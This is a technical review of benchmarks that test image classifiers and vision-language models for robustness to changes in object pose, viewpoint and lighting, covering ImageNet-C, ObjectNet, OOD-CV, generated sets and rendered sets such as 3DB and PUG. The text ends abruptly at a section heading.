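# Benchmarks for the Robustness of Vision Models to Changes in Pose and Lighting

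## Scene parameters, images and the meaning of robustness

A computer vision model takes an image and makes a prediction about it, most often the name of the object shown. Benchmarks for robustness to pose and lighting measure whether that prediction stays correct when the object turns, the camera moves or the light changes. Many of them use images rendered from 3D models instead of photographs, because a program can render the same object from any angle and under any lighting, and the experimenter knows exactly what changed between images.

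Much of this research starts from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs from the web. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested networks trained on its common version, which has 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. An image classifier gives every category a score and picks the one with the highest score. Convolutional networks such as AlexNet, Inception and ResNet compute these scores by sliding small learned filters across the image in successive layers, so that later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Vision transformers divide the image into patches and process each patch using information from all the others.

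Vision-language models relate images to text. OpenAI's CLIP turns a picture and a sentence into one list of numbers each and compares the lists, so it can sort pictures into any categories a user writes down. Later models join an image encoder to a large language model and answer questions in prose. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of these later models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL.

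### From a scene to a picture

A compact way to write down how an image comes about is

x = R(o, p, c, l, b)

where o is the object, p its pose, c the camera, l the lighting and b the background. R is the renderer, the program that computes the image x from the other five. The numbers that fill those five slots are the scene parameters. Different groups slice the scene differently: Kato, Beker and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Differentiable Rendering*, list shape, material, camera and lighting, and in the formula above shape and material both sit inside o.

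For a mesh, which describes a surface as many small triangles, Kato and colleagues divide rendering into two steps. The renderer projects all the triangles onto the picture plane and, at each pixel, keeps the one nearest the camera. It then computes the pixel's colour from the material at that spot, the direction the surface faces and the light. Simple renderers, such as the one in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018), stop there. That renderer counts only light that travels from the light source to a surface and then directly to the camera, so it omits light reflected from one surface onto another.

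Six numbers describe an object's pose. Three are angles of rotation: yaw turns the object about its vertical axis, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tips it sideways. The other three give its position left or right, up or down, and nearer or farther.

*Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) describes the camera with ten numbers: three for its position, three for the point it looks at, three for which way is up, and one for the field of view. When only the direction of view matters, two angles are enough, azimuth (the angle around the object) and elevation (the angle above or below it). *Active Open-Vocabulary Recognition* (2023) tested CLIP on a grid of 12 azimuths by 12 elevations, in steps of 30 degrees.

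Pose and viewpoint both describe how an object and a camera are placed relative to each other. Turning a mug a quarter-turn clockwise brings the same side into view as moving the camera a quarter-circle anticlockwise around it. If the lamps and the wall stay fixed, the two images still differ, because turning the mug changes which part of it the light falls on, while moving the camera changes which part of the wall appears behind it.

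Papers agree less about what belongs in l, the lighting parameters. *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes the lighting of a single-object scene with five numbers, two for the strength of the general light and the point light and three for the point light's position. Madan and colleagues use eleven numbers for each lamp (position, aim, size and colour) and put one to four lamps in a scene, which makes up to 54 numbers including those for the camera. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a test for models that control robots, varies the light's colour, its direction and the strength of highlights, and turns shadows on or off. Findings about lighting can therefore concern quite different things, depending on which parameters the experimenters varied.

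A classifier can sometimes guess an object's label from the background alone, so Alcorn and colleagues rendered their objects on a plain colour.

### One label, many images

From the side, a white mug looks like a rectangle with a loop attached, and from above it looks like a ring with a short bar sticking out. Under a red lamp it looks red, and with a single lamp behind it, the side facing the camera looks almost black. Nearly every pixel changes from one of these pictures to the next, but "mug" is the correct label for all of them.

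Pose, camera and lighting are nuisance factors here because they change the image without changing its correct label. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, give a stricter, statistical definition, in which a nuisance n affects the data but carries no information about the task y. They write this as I(y; n) = 0, where I is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. They also prove that an image can always be written as a function of its label and a nuisance that is independent of the label.

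Ordinary photographs do not meet the strict definition for pose. People usually photograph buses on their wheels and mugs on their bases, so pose in a web collection carries some information about the label, and a network can learn to rely on it. This upright, everyday view is called an object's canonical view. Some objects lack one. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) excluded pens, for example, because it used only objects with a clear upright position. A rendered dataset can meet the strict definition if its makers draw poses and lights from the same ranges for every category, as Madan and colleagues did.

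Even the looser definition fails for some images, such as a 6, which becomes a 9 when turned upside down. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) deliberately includes images that can mean something else after a half-turn, and the model's output for those images must include the rotation.

### What pixel edits cannot do

Cropping a photograph, rotating it in its own plane and shifting its colours all work from the existing pixels. Cropping discards some of them, rotation moves each one to a position given by simple geometry, and a colour shift applies the same rule to every value.

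Turning the mug in depth, however, reveals a handle that was hidden behind it, and the first photograph holds no record of what that handle looks like. *Pose Estimation for Objects with Rotational Symmetry* (2018) explains that the hidden part of a shape is absent from its projection, so infinitely many 3D solutions fit a single image. Moving a lamp raises the same difficulty. The shadow slides across the table, the highlight moves along the glaze, and each patch of surface brightens or darkens according to the way it faces. A program needs the shape and the material to compute these changes. Someone could paint the correct new picture pixel by pixel, but they would have to work out the missing scene first.

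*Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) makes this point theoretically. If every nuisance were a reversible operation on the image, like a planar rotation, a system could remove it without losing any information relevant to the task. In vision, the operations of interest act on the scene rather than the image, so this is no longer guaranteed.

Two experiments lend some support to the argument. Madan and colleagues wanted new views of real ImageNet photographs, so they used a learned model that predicts how a scene would look from a slightly different camera position. It could shift the camera along three axes but could not change the lens, aim, tilt or lighting, and it sometimes produced blurry images, which they discarded. Zeng and colleagues took 233 rendered images, found faint pixel noise that made AlexNet misclassify them, and then searched for surface, lighting and material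 settings that would render the same noisy images. With the settings they found, AlexNet gave the same wrong label in only 8 cases and the correct label in most of the others. They acknowledge that a better search might find more matches, and their renderer could not rotate the object. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that we can infer much about a model's resistance to scene changes from its resistance to pixel noise.

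### Average case and worst case

Suppose a model sees the mug in 200 different settings and names it correctly in 190. Its average-case accuracy on that mug is 95 percent, but its worst-case result is a failure because it names the mug incorrectly in at least one permitted setting. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) drew this distinction for damage to the image itself. It contrasted noise, blur or fog, occurring about as often as they do in the world, with the most harmful small change that someone could devise against a particular classifier. The same distinction applies to scenes. The section on scoring gives the exact formulas.

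*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) describes robustness in terms of an error set, which contains every input the model gets wrong. Average-case robustness depends on how likely a randomly drawn input is to fall in this set, and worst-case robustness depends on how close the set is to ordinary inputs. A model can have good average-case robustness and poor worst-case robustness, because even a small error set can be close to nearly every ordinary input.

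Madan and colleagues measured average accuracy and something close to worst-case accuracy. A ResNet-18 network trained on their renders correctly classified 75 percent of new random ones. They then started from correctly classified images and searched nearby camera settings. In 71 percent of cases they found a setting at which the network misclassified the image, after moving the camera position by an average of 1.83 percent of its range. If those starting images were typical, only about a fifth of random images are both correctly classified and free of any nearby failure the search could find. The true worst-case accuracy may be lower still, because the search can miss failures.

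The experimenter must choose a distribution of settings to compute average accuracy and a range of permitted settings to compute worst-case accuracy. Widening that range can lower worst-case accuracy but cannot raise it.

Test settings can be in-distribution, meaning inside the range on which the model was trained, or out-of-distribution, meaning outside it. Madan and colleagues can draw the line exactly because they set the ranges themselves, for instance a field of view between 35 and 100 degrees. Nobody recorded such ranges for ImageNet, so Alcorn and colleagues are making a judgement, though a very plausible one, when they call a flipped school bus out-of-distribution. Worst-case failures can also occur in-distribution, as all of those in the ResNet-18 result did.

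### Fair and unfair views

A changed view tests a model's robustness only if the image still contains enough information to determine the answer. When a mug's body hides its handle, for example, the image no longer shows the mug's exact pose. *Pose Estimation of Specific Rigid Objects* (2021) uses this case to illustrate different poses of a cup that are indistinguishable. *Shape Completion with Prediction of Uncertain Regions* (2023) has a robot's vision system mark the whole region where the hidden handle might be, which appropriately reflects the uncertainty. The object's category can also become ambiguous. A mug seen from directly below looks like a disc, so "plate" is a reasonable guess.

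Whether an image is a fair test depends on the task as well as the view. Wang and colleagues ask how far an object has rotated about its vertical axis, so they dropped 27 of their 100 objects because symmetry made their orientation ambiguous. A plain round bowl would be unsuitable for that task, but it could still be used to test whether a model can name the object.

Vision researchers call a view accidental when the camera happens to be in a special position relative to the object, and generic otherwise. *Learning to Reconstruct Shapes from Unseen Classes* (2018) tested how accidental views affect a model that reconstructs 3D shapes from a single image. In tests on 100 tables, each seen from 200 views, the model made larger errors on accidental views than on generic ones.

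Benchmark builders mostly use geometric rules to avoid images in which the object is hard to recognize. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) shifts its grid of cameras by 10 degrees so that none lines up exactly with the object. Madan and colleagues keep the object in the frame and well lit, and *Active Open-Vocabulary Recognition* excludes images of its room scenes in which the target is not visible. These rules are easy to apply and catch the worst cases, but a mug seen from below can pass a check on framing and light and still be hard to recognize. A stricter alternative is to ask people, as Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, a contest in which an image counts against a model only if every human judge agrees on what it shows.

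### Attack and defence

An attack is a procedure that searches for inputs a given model gets wrong. A white-box attack can use the model's internal weights, while a black-box attack can use only its answers. When applied to scenes, an attack keeps the same object and varies its pose, the camera or the lights. A setting that the model gets wrong is called an adversarial pose, viewpoint or lighting.

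Attacks on pixels must keep the change small so that the image's label still holds. Zeng and colleagues applied the same rule to changes in the scene, limiting how much the rendered image could change. Alcorn and colleagues dropped this limit and let the object take any pose in front of the camera. Rotating a bus, even by a large angle, doesn't change its label, so large rotations are acceptable in principle, but researchers must then show that the resulting view is fair.

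A defence is any change to a model, its training or its input that is meant to prevent such failures. The best-known defence is adversarial training, which *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors* (2023) describes as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the input on which the model's error is currently largest, and the outer problem is to adjust the model's weights to reduce that error. For pose and lighting, the inner problem would be a search over scene parameters.

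An attacker needs only one fair image to show that a model is not robust, while a defender claims that the model is robust in every permitted setting, which no finite test can confirm. Brown and colleagues proposed a contest to deal with this, in which attackers have full access to the model and the model can abstain when unsure. A single confident mistake breaks a defence, and the main prize goes to the first defence that remains unbroken for 90 days.

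## What the standard robustness test sets measure and leave out

Most published robustness scores for image classifiers come from a few public test sets, nearly all built around ImageNet's categories. Some contain damaged copies of existing photographs, some newly collected pictures, and some generated images. To interpret such a score for pose and lighting, readers need to know whether the object's pose or the light changes from image to image, and whether the makers of the set recorded the change, because nobody can trace a drop in accuracy to its cause without that record.

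### Damaged photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich built the best-known set, ImageNet-C, by damaging ImageNet's test photographs. It has 15 kinds of damage, called corruptions, each at five strengths. Three add noise, four blur the picture, and three imitate snow, frost and fog. The other five change the brightness or the contrast, warp the picture slightly, enlarge its pixels or compress it as a JPEG file. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), a forerunner of the ImageNet-C paper, sets a rule that no network should train on any of the 75 combinations of corruption and strength, since the aim is to test it on damage that was not in its training data.

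Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, which dates from 2012. Let E(c, s) be a network's error rate on corruption c at strength s, and A(c, s) the error rate of AlexNet on the same images. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(c,1) + E(c,2) + … + E(c,5)] / [A(c,1) + A(c,2) + … + A(c,5)]

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 percent by definition, and lower is better.

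A network can improve its mCE just by being better at clean photographs. Suppose AlexNet gets 45 percent of clean photographs wrong and 80 percent of foggy ones, while a newer network gets 25 and 60 percent wrong. The newer network's corruption error for fog is 60/80, or 75 percent, which looks like progress. Yet fog added 35 points of error to both networks. The 2018 paper therefore also defines a relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing:

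Relative CE(c) = Σ [E(c,s) − E(clean)] / Σ [A(c,s) − A(clean)]

with both sums running over the five strengths. In the example it comes to 35/35, or 100 percent, so there was no progress at all on fog itself. Something close to this happened in reality, because Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible changes in relative robustness between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNets.

Small differences in mCE between papers may mean little, because research groups have used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each corruption moves an image from its original and found that the steps between strengths 1 to 5 were uneven, even within ImageNet-C's own family of corruptions. It also compared two programs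 that both offer "Gaussian blur" at strengths 1 to 5 and found that the strengths did not match.

The difficulty is more basic for pose and lighting because ImageNet-C alters only the finished image. In the notation of the previous section, it applies a function to x and leaves the pose, camera and lights in R unchanged. Its brightness corruption comes closest to a change of lighting but leaves every shadow and highlight in place. Becker and colleagues' own test, COCO-Degradation, applies 59 kinds of degradation from three research traditions, including camera faults, to 5,000 photographs. All 59 also alter only the finished image.

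ImageNet-P, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published with ImageNet-C, goes slightly further. It consists of short sequences in which a photograph changes a little from frame to frame. One of the changes is a tilt, which *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes as viewpoint variation through minor 3D rotations. But only the flat photograph tilts, as if someone tipped a print away from the viewer, so no new side of the object comes into view.

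*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) offers the best evidence that robustness to corruptions predicts robustness to other changes. Its two tools ran 6,139 evaluations on 76 segmentation models, which label every pixel, and 61 object detectors, which draw boxes around objects. It scores each model by its worst result across all corruptions at a given strength, and it concludes that synthetic corruptions can serve as a proxy for real-world shifts. The real-world shifts it tested come from a set of street scenes photographed in bad weather and at night. The result is therefore a good reason to trust corrupted images as a stand-in for fog and snow, but it gives little reason to trust them as a stand-in for changes in pose, such as a bus on its side.

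### Corruptions that use depth

ImageNet-C applies fog equally to near and far objects, unlike real fog. Kar, Yeo and colleagues tried to fix such errors in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022). Their method uses a separate network to estimate, from the photograph, the distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel, then varies the strength of the corruption with that distance.

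In the usual model of fog, for example, a pixel of colour I at distance d becomes

I′ = I·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

where A is the colour of the fog and β its density. If β is 0.1 per metre, a mug one metre away keeps about 90 percent of its own colour and a wall ten metres away keeps about 37 percent. Focus works in a similar way, since the program can keep the mug sharp while it blurs the wall, or the reverse. A simulated flash brightens near surfaces more than distant ones, and a simulated sideways movement of the camera smears near surfaces more.

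*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* tested object detectors on eight corruptions of this kind: near focus, far focus, fog, low light, two kinds of motion blur, sensor noise and a reduced range of colours.

These images are more faithful to optics than those of ImageNet-C, and the flash and low-light versions do involve lighting. But a depth map covers only the visible front of an object and contains no information about its materials, so a program still cannot use it to rotate the object or move a light source.

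### New photographs, art and drawings

Four other sets replace the ImageNet photographs with different pictures of the same categories. ImageNet-V2 is a second test set, whose makers downloaded photographs from Flickr and tried to follow the original collection procedure. *OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites it as evidence that even an ordinary new batch of photographs lowers accuracy. Nobody chose a factor to vary, so the drop has no obvious explanation.

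ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified, and these images turned out to be hard for other kinds of network too. Some probably show objects from odd angles, and others may have clutter, strange backgrounds or small objects. Zhao and colleagues point out that the set cannot isolate one factor from another.

ImageNet-R contains renditions of objects, such as paintings, cartoons, toys and tattoos, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings. Both test whether a model recognizes an object without its usual colours and textures, but not whether it can handle changes in pose. Artists probably favour canonical views, as photographers do, so these sets are likely to be biased toward those views too.

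### ObjectNet

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, tried to remove that bias from real photographs. Crowd workers photographed objects in their own homes, following instructions that specified the object and a randomly chosen rotation, background and viewpoint, so a chair could end up on its back on a bed. The dataset contains 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

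The random draw is important because it brings rotation close to meeting Achille and Soatto's strict definition of a nuisance, which rotation in ordinary web photographs does not meet.

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks that led the field between 2012 and 2018, from AlexNet to PNASNet-5, on the shared categories. Performance fell by 40 to 45 percent compared with ImageNet. The newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap between the sets stayed large. The drop is more striking because the photographs are easy in other ways, with most objects in the centre of the frame and nothing in front of them.

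ObjectNet also has unusual safeguards against training on its test images. It has no training set, and its licence forbids adjusting a model's parameters on the images. Every image has a red border one pixel wide, which testers remove just before use, so anyone who suspects a leak can search a training set for the bordered version. These safeguards matter more now than in 2019 because developers now train encoders on enormous collections from the web.

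We can't tell from the headline figure how much of the drop is due to pose, because it compares photographs that differ in rotation, viewpoint and background all at once, and in everything else that separates a home snapshot from a picture on the web. Barbu and colleagues recorded the three controlled factors for every image, so we can sort the images by factor, and they report that each control lowers performance. However, they recorded the instruction that the worker followed, which is coarser than a measured camera angle. They did not control lighting, so workers used whatever light their homes had.

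### OOD-CV

OOD-CV comes closer than any other photographic set to separating the factors. Zhao and colleagues wanted each test photograph to differ from the training data in only one way, so that each drop in accuracy would have a single cause. They chose five factors: the object's shape, pose, texture and context (its surroundings), and the weather.

They began with PASCAL3D+, a collection of photographs in which each object is labelled with a category, a bounding box and a 3D pose. They took ten rigid categories from it: aeroplanes, bicycles, boats, buses, cars, chairs, dining tables, motorbikes, sofas and trains. This gave them 8,532 training images and 2,133 ordinary test images. To find unusual test images, they searched the web with odd combinations of words, such as "car" with "hotdog" or "motorbike" with "batman", and removed by hand any photograph that was unusual in more than one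 way. That left 2,632 new images.

The original collection already varied a good deal in pose and shape, so for these two factors the researchers used the existing labels to choose training images with no pose or shape that occurred in the test set. They then added photographs from the web. To record the pose in a new photograph, an annotator picked a 3D computer model that resembled the object, marked matching points on the model and the picture, and lined the two up. At least two other people checked the result. The work took about 15 minutes per image and more than 650 hours in total, which partly explains why there are so few sets like this one.

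The main classification result is for a ResNet-50. Two years later, *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with many more photographs and a sixth factor, occlusion, in which something covers part of the object. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both versions and the drop in percentage points from ordinary test images.

| Factor that changes | OOD-CV: correct | Loss | OOD-CV-v2: correct | Loss |
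|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary test images) | 85.2 | – | 83.9 | – |
| Shape | 73.2 | 12.0 | 68.7 | 15.2 |
| Pose | 73.8 | 11.4 | 76.1 | 7.8 |
| Texture | 76.2 | 9.0 | 67.6 | 16.3 |
| Context | 78.7 | 6.5 | 65.1 | 18.8 |
| Weather | 69.2 | 16.0 | 71.5 | 12.4 |
| Occlusion | not tested | – | 58.5 | 25.4 |

Every factor hurts performance in both versions, but the order is completely different. Context did the least damage in the first version and the most in the second, apart from occlusion, while pose went from the middle of the list to the bottom. Both versions used the same number of training images, so the ranking must depend heavily on which photographs the annotators happened to find for each factor. That is a reason to be wary of any general claim that pose matters more or less than weather. (The text of the second paper gives the loss from occlusion as 15.4 points, but its results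 table implies 25.4.) Occlusion is also the least natural of the six factors, since the researchers pasted cut-out animals, plants and people over the objects.

The loss of 11.4 or 7.8 points may also understate the effect of a truly new pose. The ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet before it was trained on the OOD-CV images, and PASCAL3D+ itself includes photographs from ImageNet. The "unseen" poses were unseen only in the second round of training, and the first round could have included buses from the same angles.

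The ranking also depends on the task. In the first version, the detector Faster R-CNN lost 37 points when the context changed but only about 10 when the pose did. Detectors are scored by average precision, so these points are not directly comparable with those for classification. The larger drop for context makes sense because a detector has to find the object in the whole scene, whereas Zhao and colleagues gave the classifiers images already cropped to the object. A third kind of model, which estimates the object's pose, lost 17.2 points on new poses and 18.9 on new shapes, more than on any other factor.

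Changing two factors at once reduced accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. A new context alone reduced the classifier's accuracy by 6.5 points and a new pose alone by 11.4, a total of 17.9, but both together reduced it by 24.5. With bad weather and a new pose together, accuracy fell by 35.4 points to 49.8 percent, while the separate losses add up to only 27.4. Real scenes often change in several ways at once, so tests of one factor at a time may overestimate how well a model will do outside the laboratory.

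Zhao and colleagues also tried three popular training methods that alter the training images: one repaints them in artistic styles, one (AugMix) blends several distorted copies, and one adds adversarial pixel noise. AugMix raised accuracy in unusual weather from 69.2 to 75.2 percent and on unusual textures from 76.2 to 82.1 percent. On new poses, its accuracy fell from 73.8 to 73.3 percent, and the other two methods did slightly worse. The researchers suspect this is because the methods change an object's appearance but not its geometry. In the pose-estimation task, a model called NeMo, which carries an explicit 3D representation of the object, scored 56.9 percent on new poses, compared with 45.2 percent for the standard model, though it also led by 4.3 points on ordinary images.

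Finally, replacing the ResNet-50 with a transformer of similar size made no clear difference to the losses. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, however, found that transformer-based models did significantly better at segmentation under corruptions. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast is another sign that results on corrupted images may not carry over to changes in the scene.

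### Generated and edited images

Photographing or finding thousands of unusual scenes is slow, so several groups have used image generators instead. Most use a diffusion model, a network that refines random noise step by step into an image that fits a written description. ImageNet-D (2024) used such a model to generate objects with unlikely backgrounds, textures and materials, then kept the images that several existing classifiers misclassified. The descriptions specify the object's material and location but not the angle from which it is seen.

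Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, wanted graded changes, as in ImageNet-C, but with realistic content. A street can have a dusting of snow or be buried in it, and a model might cope with the first and fail on the second. For each category and each kind of change, they trained a small add-on to the diffusion model's weights. The modified weights are

θ* = θ + s·θ(add-on)

and by raising the number s they move gradually from a clear scene to a heavy snowfall. The benchmark has 14 changes, eight of style (such as cartoon, graffiti and plush toy) and six of weather (such as fog and sandstorm), in 100 ImageNet categories and at five strengths. Counting the unaltered pictures, that makes 192,168 images.

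Image generators sometimes leave out the object when the change is strong, which would make the test unfair. Dünkel and colleagues therefore filtered the images with CLIP and DINOv2, another encoder. Human judges found that about 1 percent of the remaining images no longer showed the right category.

The graded design allows a new measurement, the failure point, which is the smallest strength s at which a model gets a given image wrong. It also shows that a single average can mislead, because the best model depends on the strength of the change. As pictures became more like paintings, a standard vision transformer beat its rivals at low strengths but fell behind them at high ones. A test of pose could use the same design, with the angle of rotation in place of s.

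CNS-Bench cannot supply such a test because it is designed to hold pose as steady as possible. A diffusion model sets the layout of a picture in its first steps and the details later. Dünkel and colleagues therefore switch the add-on off for the first quarter of the steps, so that the object keeps its place and outline as the snow increases.

They also used their images to criticize OOD-CV. A ResNet-50 trained on the OOD-CV data stayed at around 95 percent on the generated weather until s reached 1.5, and even at higher settings it did better than on OOD-CV's real weather photographs. They attribute this to other differences between the real photographs and the training data, such as image quality and size, so that the factors are not completely separate. This is plausible, and would apply to the pose photographs as well. But generated snow may also be easier to see through than real snow,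 or generated objects may be more typical of their category.

COVAR is the generated set that includes changes in viewpoint. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet categories and used an editing model to place each object in front of 20 backgrounds. They then altered each of the 33,000 resulting images in 11 ways. Nine are changes of scale, flips, a shift, a crop and a rotation in the picture plane. For the other two, they used Zero123++, a model that generates views of an object from other angles based on a single picture.

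The best of the 18 CLIP-type models tested got 65.2 percent right when only the background changed. Accuracy fell to 61.7 percent when the picture was also rotated in its plane by up to 45 degrees, and to 36.7 percent when the viewpoint changed. The 25-point gap between the last two results illustrates how poorly accuracy under planar rotation predicts accuracy under rotation in depth.

Of the 18 models Agarwal and colleagues tested, 12 scored lower on changed viewpoints than on changed scale, although the researchers call scale the hardest of their changes and some models did score lowest on it. To find out which part of a picture a model relied on, the researchers hid groups of image patches and measured how much the match with the category name weakened. The share of the best model's errors driven by the background rose from 15.9 to 30.4 percent when the object was small, but only to 16.8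 percent when the viewpoint changed. This suggests that when the viewpoint changed, the models' errors came mostly from misidentifying the object itself.

These effects are large, but errors in the generated images may account for some of the loss. Zero123++ has to fill in whatever the original photograph did not show, and here another model had already edited its input images. A generated back view of a hermit crab is not a fair test if it doesn't look like a real hermit crab. Photographs or renders of real shapes avoid this problem, and COVAR's figures would be more convincing if some of its viewpoints had matching photographs.

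### How much of pose and lighting the sets cover

The table sets out what varies in each set, whether anyone recorded the scene parameters, and where the images come from.

| Set | What varies | Scene parameters recorded? | Kind of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather effects, brightness, compression | No, only the type and strength of damage | Altered photographs |
| 3D Common Corruptions | Focus, fog, camera shake, flash, low light | Estimated distances only | Altered photographs |
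| ImageNet-V2 | Nothing on purpose | No | Photographs |
| ImageNet-A | Difficulty for one ResNet-50 | No | Photographs |
| ImageNet-R | Medium and style | No | Pictures of artworks, toys and the like |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawing instead of photograph | No | Drawings |
| ImageNet-D | Background, texture, material | In words only | Synthetic |
| CNS-Bench | Style and weather, in five strengths | No, only the type and strength of change | Synthetic |
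| ObjectNet | Rotation, viewpoint, background | Yes, as instructions to the photographer | Photographs |
| OOD-CV | Pose, shape, texture, context, weather | Pose measured; the rest by label | Photographs |
| COVAR | Background, viewpoint, scale, planar edits | Type of edit, but not the object's pose | Edited photographs |

Developers of current image encoders use much the same test sets. Meta's 2025 report on DINOv3, an encoder trained without labels, tests classification on ImageNet-V2, -A, -R, -Sketch and -C and on ObjectNet. Google's 2025 report on SigLIP 2, a CLIP-type encoder, uses ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet.

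The standard tests therefore do cover pose to some extent, since both reports include ObjectNet, and a model that recognized only canonical views would do badly on it. But both reports give ObjectNet as a single accuracy, which combines the effects of rotation, viewpoint and background, so a reader cannot tell from it how far an object can turn before the encoder fails. An encoder could also gain several points by recognizing objects better in cluttered bedrooms, with no improvement on rotated objects.

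COVAR suggests what such a summary can miss. Among its 18 models, the four versions of SigLIP 2 scored between 55 and 65 percent with changed backgrounds and between 26 and 34 percent with changed viewpoints. Even if errors in the generated images explain much of that difference, it is large enough to justify a separate test of viewpoint changes.

OOD-CV has the measured poses that ObjectNet lacks, but it covers only ten categories. Other sets address the problem more directly. Rendered sets such as PUG and 3DB use deliberately chosen poses, and ImageNet-V collects viewpoints that make classifiers fail. Neither encoder's classification tests include the rendered sets or ImageNet-V.

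The standard sets cover lighting less well than pose. The closest they come to testing it is a brightness change in ImageNet-C, a simulated flash in 3D Common Corruptions and the effects of weather on the light in OOD-CV. None of the eleven sets records where the light in a picture comes from.

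## How a rendered object benchmark is built

Someone has to specify where the mug, the camera and the lamps are before a renderer can draw a mug, so a rendered benchmark can include the record of pose and lighting that most photographic sets lack. But its makers must also create or obtain everything that would already exist in a photographed scene, including the mug, the room around it and the daylight from the window. They choose categories and 3D models, set up a scene, decide what to vary and how widely, and pick the combinations to render. After rendering, they save the parameters and discard images that would be unfair tests.

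*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes software from MIT and Microsoft Research that automates much of this work. The user supplies 3D objects and environments and lists the changes to test, which 3DB calls controls. A search policy picks the settings for each scene, the 3D program Blender renders it, and the model under test classifies the image. 3DB logs everything, and the user explores the log in a dashboard.

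*PUG* (Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues, 2023) instead provides finished images, rendered at Meta with the Unreal game engine. Two of its datasets, PUG: Animals and PUG: ImageNet, illustrate opposite ways of choosing which combinations to render.

### Classes and assets

To test existing classifiers without retraining them, a builder needs assets that match ImageNet's 1,000 categories. PUG: ImageNet has 724 assets for 151 of the categories. Leclerc and colleagues collected 19 assets for 16 categories, taking some from an existing collection of household objects and scanning others they bought on Amazon.

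A rendered object benchmark is limited to categories for which good 3D models were available. PUG: ImageNet includes laptops, bathtubs and cheeseburgers but no dogs, although more than 100 of ImageNet's categories are dog breeds. Its results may therefore not apply to telling similar animals apart.

Someone also has to match each asset to a category. The example configuration for 3DB points to a file that maps its objects to ImageNet labels, and those mappings affect the score because some ImageNet categories overlap. When Leclerc and colleagues filled a rendered mug with coffee and diluted the coffee with water or milk, a ResNet-18's predictions shifted towards labels such as "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle". "Cup" is a reasonable label for a mug, but it counts as an error if the file accepts only "coffee mug".

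They ran the coffee experiment because the network did worse when the inside of the mug was visible. Mugs in ImageNet's photographs usually have coffee in them, but the 3D mug was empty. The network gave the same answer for every mixture of liquids at only 20.7 percent of the viewpoints tested. Some of the apparent effect of looking into the mug from above may therefore come from the missing coffee.

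PUG: ImageNet has fewer than five assets per category on average, and rendering more pictures of the same five mugs cannot replace a sixth mug. Suppose a category has k assets with m images each, and let ρ be the correlation between a model's results on two images of the same asset. For estimating accuracy on the category in general, these images are worth about as much as

n = k·m / [1 + (m − 1)·ρ]

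images of different objects. With five mugs, 122 images of each and a ρ of 0.3, the 610 images are worth about 16. Even a million images per mug would be worth fewer than 17. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, but any substantial correlation has a similar effect. PUG: Animals has a single asset for each animal, so it can test whether a network recognizes one particular elephant in many settings, but not whether it recognizes elephants.

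### Licences and the supply of assets

Builders can't use every 3D model on the web, because they aren't free to publish pictures of all of them. The most permissive licence in common use is CC0, which lets anyone use a model for any purpose without giving credit. Poly Haven's *project lighthouse challenge* invites 3D artists to have their work published under CC0. The CC BY licence requires credit, so Epic Games' *Quixel Presentation* credits the makers of a camping pot, two car wrecks and a model of Mont Blanc by name. Other assets on a list kept by the Academy Software Foundation can't be used commercially or are covered by a company's own terms.

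A benchmark that combines assets under different licences has to follow the strictest licence or leave out the assets it covers. Bordes and colleagues release their images for non-commercial use only and forbid training generative models on them. They also say that if an artist asks them to remove an asset, they will stop hosting the version that contains it. Scores from before and after such a removal would come from different images.

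Licence records can also become inaccurate. According to Epic Games' *migrating assets to fab*, artists who move their models from Sketchfab to the newer marketplace Fab may have to re-enter the licence type by hand. A careful builder would therefore save a copy of each model's licence when downloading it.

Programs that generate 3D models could increase the supply of objects for these benchmarks. The survey *From Visual Synthesis to Interactive Worlds* (2026) lists what interactive software requires of such models besides a convincing appearance, including a well-formed mesh, a proper texture layout and physically based materials. A test of lighting needs physically based materials because if a generator paints a highlight into the colour of a mug, the highlight will stay in place when the lamp moves.

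Leclerc and colleagues note that photogrammetry, which builds a 3D model from photographs, tends to store reflections as part of an object's colour and cannot capture how metallic or reflective its surface is. They corrected their scanned objects by hand, which is manageable for 19 objects but would be slow for 724.

### The scene around the object

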